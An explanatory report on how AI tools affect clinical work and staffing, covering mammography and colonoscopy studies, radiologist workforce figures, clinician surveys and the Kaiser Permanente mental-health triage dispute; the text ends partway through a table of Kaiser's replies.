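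The "normal" tag may have made readers less careful. The AI group's readers found 20 cancers among 154,891 women with the tag, and the control group's readers found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group's readers would have found about 36. These numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this bias may help the tag prevent unnecessary recalls.

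The radiologists' freedom to choose also made the two groups hard to compare. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the Vara viewer, which could show them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained more low-risk women. They switched because the Vara viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers had marked the images in the same software.

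| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women without the "normal" tag | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They weighted the cases so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them "normal". After this adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group also had 2.5% fewer recalls, but that difference could be due to chance.

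The result for cancers is more convincing than the one for recalls. Readers with AI found more cancers even before the adjustment, and the gap was wider among women without the "normal" tag. But recalls were 16% higher in the AI group before the adjustment. Correcting only for the tags would have widened that gap, so the reversal must come from correcting for individual radiologists, some of whom recall more women than others. The conclusion that AI didn't increase recalls therefore depends heavily on the statistical model.

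Some bias may also remain in the result for cancers. Among mammograms without the "normal" tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, unless the weighting for radiologists removed this difference too. Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were in situ. This is a larger share than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here. The paper has no figures for interval cancers.

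PRAIM didn't measure whether AI saved time, because the researchers couldn't record reading times in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on cases tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, but easy images take less time with or without a tag. Two people still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues calculated, without testing it on patients, that if radiologists skipped the cases tagged "normal", they would do 56.7% fewer readings and still find 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

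### Arbitration when AI replaces the second reader

When AI replaces the second reader, people still have to settle its disagreements with the first reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured this extra work with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They compared the original pair of readers with the original first reader plus Google's mammography software. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in the clinic, but their decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

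| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every case that either reader would recall |
| Readings with two people | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Readings with one person and AI | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations with two people | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one person and AI | 2,158 (+142%) | 3,125 (+22%) |
| Estimated change in reading time | −36% | −44% |

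Arbitrations rose by a much smaller percentage at Centre 2, mainly because it already arbitrated so many cases. The absolute increases differed less, with 567 extra arbitrations at Centre 2 and 1,267 at Centre 1.

To estimate the time saved, Warren and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, a ratio from a 2005 British study. At Centre 1, the 1,267 extra arbitrations would take as long as 6,335 readings. Subtracting these from the 23,019 readings saved leaves 16,684, or 36% of the original 46,038.

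This calculation leaves out the time the centres already spent on arbitration. If the starting total includes that time, the savings fall to 33% and 34%, and the difference between the centres almost disappears. The software also couldn't process 8.7% of the mammograms, for instance those that showed breast implants or included more than the usual four images. Two people would still have to read those, which lowers the saving to about 31% across both centres. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar saving of 32% in a simulation with the same software.

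The ratio of five may also be too low, because more than one person usually takes part in an arbitration. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report average times from Norway's screening programme of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a consensus discussion. Two or three radiologists attend each discussion, so it uses about as much of their time as eight readings. In their own estimates, Hovda and colleagues rounded the times up to one minute and five minutes to allow for work that the system doesn't record, which makes a discussion equal to 12.5 readings. Applied to the two London centres, these ratios give the following savings as a share of all reading and arbitration time, leaving aside the women whose images the software couldn't process:

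| Time for one arbitration | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 33% | 34% |
| 8 readings | 24% | 27% |
| 12.5 readings | 13% | 20% |

A programme that replaces its second reader with AI would therefore probably still save time, but much less than the 50% drop in readings suggests. Centre 1 would need fewer people to read mammograms, but it would have to arbitrate more than twice as many cases, and that extra work may fall to its most experienced staff.

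Replacing the second reader with AI didn't make screening less accurate. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those no reader spotted at the original screening.

The AI had flagged many of these interval cancers, but the arbitrators rejected most of its findings. Before arbitration, the AI or its human partner had flagged 32% of them, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, 9% and 6% remained flagged. In the simulation, replacing the second reader with the same software increased the number of cancers found by 17.7%. When people arbitrated, the number rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be due to chance.

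The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, often with good reason. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the software couldn't do. They correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. If they had accepted every recommendation they rejected, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each extra woman with cancer, compared with about four at present. More accurate marks would probably help more than telling arbitrators to trust the AI.

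### Sorting mammograms by risk

A programme can avoid many of these disagreements by using the AI to decide how many people read a mammogram, as MASAI did, instead of counting the AI's assessment alongside theirs. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) favour this approach in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review that pooled 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations.

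| | Sorting by risk | Replacing a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, compared with usual reading | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 2% fewer (8% fewer to 5% more) |
| Women recalled, compared with usual reading | 11% fewer (4% to 18% fewer) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Sorting reduced initial readings by 44% to 70%. Sossavi and colleagues concluded that replacing a reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration", and the London results suggest a smaller shift of this kind. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, the extra arbitrations used up 28% of the saved time at Centre 1 and 13% at Centre 2. If it takes as long as 12.5 readings, they used up 69% and 31%.

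Some of the extra time that sorting saves in this comparison also comes from giving up a human check, which has little to do with arbitration. Apart from MASAI, the sorting designs in the review let the software clear the lowest-risk mammograms without any human reading. A programme that required one reader for every woman would save less time. Most of the studies were simulations on past mammograms, which cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the AI.

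The threshold for flagging a mammogram matters under either approach. In a Danish simulation in the review, AI replaced the second reader at two thresholds. At the more sensitive one, one radiologist with AI found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists but recalled 3.4% of women instead of 2.7%. At the stricter one, recalls stayed at 2.7%, but the radiologist with AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

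### Screen reading as a share of radiologists' work

Even a large cut in the time spent reading screening mammograms may save radiologists little of their total working time. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres for 2024, when the centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist posts and screened about 247,000 women. Reading every mammogram twice, at a minute per reading, took the equivalent of 6.5 full-time posts, or 9% of the radiologists' work. If AI replaced one of the two readers, that share would fall to 4.5%. Hovda and colleagues describe the effect on total workload as low to moderate.

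Radiologists spend most of their time on work outside screening, such as examining women who have symptoms. Reading images takes up only 42% of their screening time. Consensus discussions take 2.9 posts, and assessing women after a recall takes about 6.3 posts, at an hour per woman.

The saving of 3.3 posts would also be spread over 16 centres, averaging about a fifth of a post each and about a third at the largest. No centre could therefore employ one fewer radiologist, but it could use the time saved for other patients. The saving may be even smaller, because the estimate assumes a minute per reading and the average was 41 seconds, although Norwegian readers told the researchers that a minute was realistic.

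A small increase in other tasks could cancel the saving. Norway discusses every case that either reader scores above "clearly negative", so its procedure resembles Centre 2's. If consensus discussions rose by 22%, as they did at Centre 2, the extra discussions would use about 0.6 of the 3.3 posts saved. Recalls matter more, because a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would add enough assessments to use up the whole saving. In MASAI and PRAIM, recalls rose much less than that or not at all, but the Norwegian figures show why a programme should track total working hours as well as the number of readings.

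### Removing the first reader in eye screening

A Spanish hospital calculated a far larger reduction for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. At the University Hospital of Navarre, specially trained GPs look at photographs of each patient's eyes and refer suspicious or unreadable ones to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an in-person examination. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a recommendation from NaIA-RD, an AI tool developed for the hospital. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, compared 19,828 screenings from before the tool's introduction with 22,962 from afterwards.

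During the later period, GPs and ophthalmologists looked at sets of photographs 26,318 times. If the AI had replaced the GPs and sent its referrals straight to the ophthalmologists, there would have been 6,125 viewings, 77% fewer. This estimate comes from past records, not a trial. The GPs looked at every patient's photographs throughout, so the hospital didn't save any viewings.

In this calculation, work also moves to more specialised doctors. The GPs' 22,962 viewings would fall to zero, but ophthalmologists would receive 1.84 times as many referrals. The hospital might still save doctors' time overall, because the extra work would cancel the saving only if ophthalmologists spent about eight times as long on each case as GPs. But it would need enough ophthalmologists to handle the extra referrals.

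The percentage is larger than in breast screening because the AI would remove a whole stage of reading and most patients would never reach the next one. But it is a poor guide to the effect on jobs, because the four GPs shared only about 6,600 viewings a year. The study didn't measure how long these took, but at two minutes each they would take about 220 hours, less than a fifth of one full-time post by the Norwegian definition.

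Pinto and colleagues argue that the AI could safely work alone because the GPs rarely caught it missing a serious case. The GPs referred only 180 patients whom the AI would have cleared, and most of these had no retinopathy. But the GPs may not have been good enough at finding missed cases for this to show that the AI is safe. In a small test set, they identified 43% of the patients who needed a referral, while the AI identified 94%. Patients whom both the AI and the GP cleared didn't go on to an ophthalmologist, so the records can't show how many of them had the disease.

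The records give stronger evidence that the GPs rejected good advice. One GP, who handled almost half the patients, followed only 23% of the AI's recommendations to refer. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases in which GPs had seen mild disease but rejected the AI's advice to refer, and agreed with the AI in 93%.

Screening seems to have improved after the tool came into use. The share of patients whom ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.1% in 2018–2019 to 4.7% in 2022–2023, while GPs referred fewer patients overall. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the apparent improvement.

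### Unaided skill after working with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The doctor still carries out the whole procedure, so the software doesn't save staff time. It may add work, because doctors who use it remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026).

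Colonoscopy has nevertheless provided the best-known evidence on deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

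The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation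 or erosion?* adds seasonal changes as another possible explanation. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, which might have dropped anyway if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the software on, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because working with it had already made doctors worse without it. But a change in patients or workload that lowered detection both with and without AI would also fit these figures.

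The doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to find polyps, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less focused and motivated when the AI was off. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, so doctors probably missed mostly the less dangerous ones.

In their published response, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended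 regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' results with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

Two other studies found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes one by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at a single centre for three years and matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI didn't fall after the centre introduced the software, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. The team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

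Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

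| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase began well over a year after the first, so normal progress could have offset some deskilling. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

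The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors worked with and without AI during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. That would be only partly reassuring, because most services that adopt AI will keep using it, and the risk arises when it fails or misses something.

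In mammography, the risk to radiologists' skill probably depends on how a programme uses the software. A radiologist who sees the AI's marks may come to rely on them. One who reads independently, with AI as the other reader, still practises the full task, but would do so less often. Norway's 95 screening radiologists read an average of about 5,200 mammograms a year, and replacing the second reader with AI would cut this to 2,600. The programme could keep up each radiologist's practice by using fewer readers, but it would then have fewer people to call on if the software failed.

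## Surveys and workforce figures

Surveys can show what clinicians expect AI to do to their work and what they say it has changed so far, but researchers need staff counts to find out how many people health services employ. Expectations, reported changes and staff counts can suggest different effects. For example, a radiologist might expect AI to reduce the workload, report that it hasn't yet, and work in a department that has just stopped hiring because it ran out of money.

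### What clinicians expect

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey from April 2026 in which 24% of licensed American psychologists said that patients will one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. A larger share (40%) were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available.

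The association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists, and 1,242 responded, which it reports as a completion rate of 6.3%. The margin of sampling error for the 24% figure is about 2.4 percentage points either way. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because psychologists with strong views on chatbots may have been more willing to respond.

About a third of the psychologists (35%) said patients were using AI as an additional mental health professional. But they could describe only the patients they see, not people who use a chatbot instead of a psychologist, so the survey can't show whether chatbots are reducing demand for therapy.

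In the American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% of the psychiatrists surveyed considered AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies, and 38% thought AI would make professionals more effective.

Survey answers about AI replacing clinicians depend on whether the question concerns whole jobs or parts of them. TechTarget reports that 80% of nurses in one survey thought AI would not replace clinicians but would become a critical assistant within five to ten years. That statement combines two predictions, so the other 20% may expect to be replaced or may just doubt that AI will be much use. In *Assessing nurses’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan*, 199 of 400 nurses thought AI could replace aspects of nursing work, a view consistent with the statement in the first survey.

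Some fear of replacement is also common outside health care. In a survey of American workers reported in National Academies slides, 38% worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete.

Many doctors would welcome handing some of their tasks to AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Asked how AI might affect wellbeing and burnout, 70% chose "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks", which the association counts as a benefit.

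The American Medical Association found that 70% of the same physicians were somewhat or very concerned that current students and trainees would lose skills, while 28% were as concerned about losing their own. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 (21%). Trainees may well be at greater risk because they are still learning these skills. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study were highly experienced, so senior physicians may be too confident.

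### What clinicians say has changed

In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of physicians who reported using at least one AI tool at work rose from 48% in 2024 to 72%. Part of the rise could come from changes to the survey, which listed 17 possible uses instead of 15 and counted some incomplete responses for the first time. The figure of over 80% in the association's summary includes 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered.

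Physicians' most common use of AI was summarising research and standards of care (39%). 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to help with diagnosis.

Psychologists seem to use generative AI less. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, surveyed 1,077 people and found that 30.5% of those who answered the question used it for work daily or weekly. More than a third had never used it for work. Among those who had, the most common purpose was looking up or checking information, which has little direct effect on who carries out assessments or therapy.

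It is unclear exactly how many psychiatrists use AI. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists, most don't use AI in their practice and 26% use it to take notes. The association's later summary of its 2026 member survey reports that 20% use it to take notes and 40% have never used AI in their practice.

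Using AI doesn't necessarily save time. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that 44% of 2,240 American nurses used AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier. But half of the users said their last use had saved little or no time. The tool may have been slow, or checking its output may have taken as long as doing the task. Among nurses who had received training, 24% said AI saved them more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without training.

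Incredible Health, a recruitment company that sells AI products to hospitals, concludes from its survey of nurses that training saves time and that using AI reduces fear of it. Of the nurses who regularly used AI, 37% were less worried about it taking their job than a year earlier, compared with 12% of those who only watched colleagues use it. But nurses who fear AI may avoid using it, and hospitals that train their staff may save time because they also buy better tools. Neither this survey nor the American Medical Association's gives a response rate.

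British radiology departments also report little relief. Three-quarters of them now use AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, which covers a census by the Royal College of Radiologists. The most common use, in 58% of departments, is to help find features of interest on scans. Only 11% use AI to draft reports, and 24% of those say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in radiology.

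These are department heads' impressions, not measured hours, and a department could save time on each scan while its total workload grew. They don't contradict the large savings in breast screening, where AI replaced a second reader, because a radiologist still has to read a scan when software marks features on it.

McKinsey surveyed more than 500 American nurses for *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* and reached a similar conclusion. AI has mostly been added to nurses' existing work and has left the fundamentals of care largely unchanged.

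### Checking as a new kind of work

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as coordinating a referral. One physician expected it to save a huge amount of time. A nurse thought that the work "doesn't really go away. It just shifts", because staff would have to monitor the system. Another physician expected the work to change but not decrease, because of having to check everything.

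The researchers call this extra work "second-order workload". It includes looking for errors, deciding whether an automated step was appropriate, and taking over when the system can't handle a case. The amount would depend on how reliable the system was. But physicians expected to remain responsible for whatever it did, so they would have reason to check even a reliable system closely.

Most of these accounts were predictions about systems the participants didn't yet use. Each interview began with a standard briefing on agentic AI, which may have influenced the answers. The participants were also volunteers. The researchers sent requests to 30 clinics and departments, which passed them on to staff, so the response rate is unknown. The interviews help identify the kinds of checking that staff expect, but they can't show how many hours it would take.

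Clinicians already do some of this checking when they use ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Preston, Habli and colleagues argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026) that the clinician's review of the draft is "a fragile safeguard". The draft appears only after the consultation, so the clinician must check it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. Most drafts look good enough, and omissions or small changes in meaning are hard to spot. The hospital probably bought the tool to save time, which pressures clinicians to check quickly.

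Errors the doctor misses in an AI scribe's draft create work for staff who weren't at the appointment. If the doctor says a scan might be worth considering and the note records it as planned, a clerk may have to find out whether to book it. Suppose the scribe saves the doctor 5 minutes of writing per patient, and checking the draft takes 3. Over 20 patients, the doctor gains 40 minutes. If other staff spend 15 minutes sorting out each of two notes, the hospital as a whole gains only 10 minutes, but a study that timed only the doctor would show a gain of 40.

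Preston and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They acknowledge early studies in which clinicians with scribes spent less time on notes, and present the extra work for other staff as plausible but unproven. They advise treating checking as a safety task with its own time in the schedule. In some settings, they would have clinicians write the important judgements themselves and use the software only to organise and recall information.

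Radiologists also have to check work unrelated to AI. Understaffed hospitals send scans to private companies, and 90% of radiology leaders are concerned that the resulting reports need double-checking, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

### Radiologist numbers and Hinton's forecast

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, a period that has now passed.

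The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* has detailed figures on the UK profession, based on responses from the heads of all the country's radiology departments. HealthManagement's summary, *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, reports that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of more than 2,300 full-time posts, and that the gap could reach 40% by 2030. If the 32% is a share of the number needed, the country needs about 7,200 full-time consultants and has about 4,900.

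The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, and any estimate of how many a country needs involves judgement. But other figures also suggest a shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports that the UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, including trainees, compared with an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that nearly a million scan results in England took more than a month. The NHS spent a record £362 million on short-term cover in 2025, which suggests that the need for radiologists is not falling.

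The workforce also grew, by 4.7% in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, but demand for CT and MRI scans rose by 8%, so demand per radiologist rose by about 3%. In the United States, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes rising use of imaging, heavier workloads for radiologists and growing concern about patients' access.

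Hinton was right about part of the technology. In breast screening, one radiologist with AI can now do as well as two without it. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, at least for the UK, where following it in 2016 would have made today's shortage much worse. Reading images is only part of the job, as the Norwegian staffing figures showed. The forecast has failed so far, but radiologist numbers could still fall. The census describes 2025, when departments used AI mainly to point out findings and few used it to draft reports.

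The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) said that "AI does not mean we need fewer doctors", as quoted in Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, its response to England's EDITH trial, the college said that AI for reading mammograms would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

For AI to close the UK's 32% shortfall in consultants without any hiring, each consultant would have to do 47% more work in the same hours, or 67% more if the shortfall reached 40%. If AI let every consultant do 10% more, the shortfall would drop to about 25%, and the UK would still need roughly 1,800 more consultants. A workforce plan could reasonably count on some gain from AI, but replacing recruitment would take a far larger gain than most departments report today.

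### Why staffing totals can't isolate AI

Even if radiologist numbers did start to fall, the total wouldn't show whether AI was the cause. Several things changed in British radiology departments at the same time:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that use AI | 69% | 75% |
| Departments with a freeze on hiring radiologists | 19% | 36% |
| Spending on outsourced scan reports | £216 million | £241 million |

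Hiring freezes would be a more obvious explanation than AI for a drop in radiology job adverts, since some departments stopped recruiting while they were short of radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 15% of departments had a continuing freeze on new posts only and 12% had one on all radiology recruitment. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wrote to a health minister about the freezes, as it explains in *RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes*.

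Outsourcing moves work off a hospital's payroll without reducing the amount of work people do. A department could lose two radiologists and pay a company whose radiologists read the same scans. Tasks can also pass to staff in other, often lower-paid, professions. In English breast screening, radiographers can already do both readings of a mammogram, so the number of radiologists who read mammograms could fall even if AI were not used.

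Staff also leave for their own reasons. In England, radiologists who left in the past five years were in their early fifties on average, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology and Clinical Oncology Workforce Censuses* (2026). In Incredible Health's survey, 41% of nurses expected to be working at the bedside in five years, 70% were physically and emotionally exhausted, and 52% had experienced violence at work in the past year.

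In Britain, the Royal College of Nursing says that growth in the number of registered nurses is collapsing while patients' needs become more complex. In its survey of more than 13,000 nursing staff, a quarter said there were so few registered nurses on their last shift that patients faced a high risk of harm. Under those conditions, a slowdown in nurse numbers would be a poor indicator of whether AI has reduced hospitals' need for nurses.

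Rising demand can also hide a real effect of AI on staffing. The estimated saving in Norway's breast screening programme, about 5% of radiologist posts, is smaller than the 8% rise in British demand for CT and MRI in a single year. Therapist numbers would be just as hard to interpret, because the rise in referrals to NHS Talking Therapies works out at 6.5% a year or more. At that rate, new referrals would use up a 5% saving in staff time in less than a year, and the service would keep hiring even though the AI had worked as intended.

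A more informative study would compare departments that adopted the same tool at different times, and track their posts, working hours, outsourced scans and budgets before and after. The radiologists' census already covers AI use and hiring freezes in every department, so the college could check whether departments that use AI to draft reports have recruited fewer people than similar ones that don't. It would have to allow for the possibility that the departments with the worst shortages are the keenest to try AI, in which case AI use and unfilled posts would appear together even if the software had never replaced anyone.

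## Disputes over AI replacing front-line staff

A dispute in one workplace can show who did a task before AI software arrived and who does it now, which national staffing totals can't. The best-documented dispute concerns Kaiser Permanente's mental health services in Northern California. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 therapists and other staff there, and much of the public evidence comes from its complaints to the state's health plan regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care.

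### From therapists to clerks and an online form

Until late 2023, licensed therapists triaged new patients by phone, usually in 10 to 15 minutes. According to the National Union of Healthcare Workers, a therapist new to triage spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague, who then watched the newcomer take calls.

Kaiser began changing this in late 2023, when it introduced the e-visit questionnaire for people who think they have anxiety or depression. In January 2024 it also opened a central phone line on which clerks, who need only a high school diploma, ask the first questions. An earlier complaint, NUHW (2025), includes photographs of the clerks' scripts, which the union says whistleblowers supplied after Kaiser refused to.

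A clerk asks an adult caller one to four questions, depending on the answers. The first is whether the caller has had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else in the last five days. If so, the clerk transfers the call to a regional centre staffed by licensed clinicians. Otherwise the clerk can book an appointment within ten business days or refer the caller to an outside therapy company or a Kaiser programme. Since April 2025, clerks have also been able to book urgent appointments within 48 hours. A Kaiser manager confirmed this in a message to staff, which is reproduced in the complaint.

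The union says these calls typically last less than three minutes. For every 1,000 callers, therapists would have spent about 170 to 250 hours under the old system. Under the new one, clerks would spend less than 50 hours, and therapists would spend additional time on the callers who are transferred. Most of that saving comes from asking fewer questions and having less qualified staff ask them. Clerks with a printed flow chart could save nearly as much, so the phone system is only loosely a case of AI replacing staff.

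Anderson's *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks* describes an April 2025 complaint about Kaiser in Southern California. The union says clerks there type callers' answers into a program from a company called Lucet, which tells them what kind of appointment to book. Lucet says it doesn't use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions.

There is less evidence on jobs. Romeo (2026) interviewed Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, for *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*. Khalsa's team has shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. Romeo doesn't say whether the other six were laid off, left or moved to other work. Some local triage work may also have gone to therapists at the regional centre, so this team's losses can't be used to estimate losses across the region.

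### Four visits to the online tool

The July 2026 complaint describes four e-visits between 23 April and 8 June, each with a different level of symptoms, and includes screenshots of them.

| Symptoms entered | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
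| Mild | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Moderate | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| Severe | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

The severe case is the most worrying. Its scores are the highest possible, which means the person had every listed symptom, including hopelessness, nearly every day. The tool offered links for booking therapy but no guidance on how soon the first appointment should be. It also leaves out the PHQ-9's ninth question, on self-harm, so someone who clicks past the opening page's advice to phone a clinic can report the worst possible score without being asked about suicide.

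The mild and moderate cases are harder to judge. Meru Health's programme lasts 12 weeks and includes up to four video or phone sessions with a licensed therapist, according to Romeo. Many patients with depression in England's public service also start with brief guided treatment, so this may be a reasonable first step for some people. But the tool gave the moderate patient nothing else to book, and it hadn't asked about past treatment, mania or drinking.

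In the minimal case, the tool stopped after the first four questions, two from each questionnaire. Clinics often use short screens like this because depression normally involves low mood or a loss of interest, but some patients play down those symptoms. If the tool uses only the first page to determine when to stop, a patient who scored 1 there for depression could have scored up to 18 more on the skipped questions, which would make the depression moderately severe.

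The timestamps on the screenshots support the union's claim that no clinician reads the answers before the recommendation appears, but they don't show whether anyone reads them later. The professional review that Kaiser promises within four hours could still happen after the recommendation, but by then a patient might have booked the wrong treatment or given up. Kaiser could clear this up by publishing how often a clinician reviews the answers and how often that changes the recommendation.

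### Kaiser's replies

Kaiser rejects the union's account and has responded to different parts of it in statements to Anderson, KQED, Newsday and CalMatters, whose report Piedmont Exedra republished. Its responses about clerks' duties and call times come mainly from the Southern California dispute.

| | Documented | Alleged by NUHW | Kaiser's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-visit decisions | Screenshots show recommendations within seconds | An algorithm chooses the level of care without a clinician | The tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity; licensed professionals make clinical decisions |
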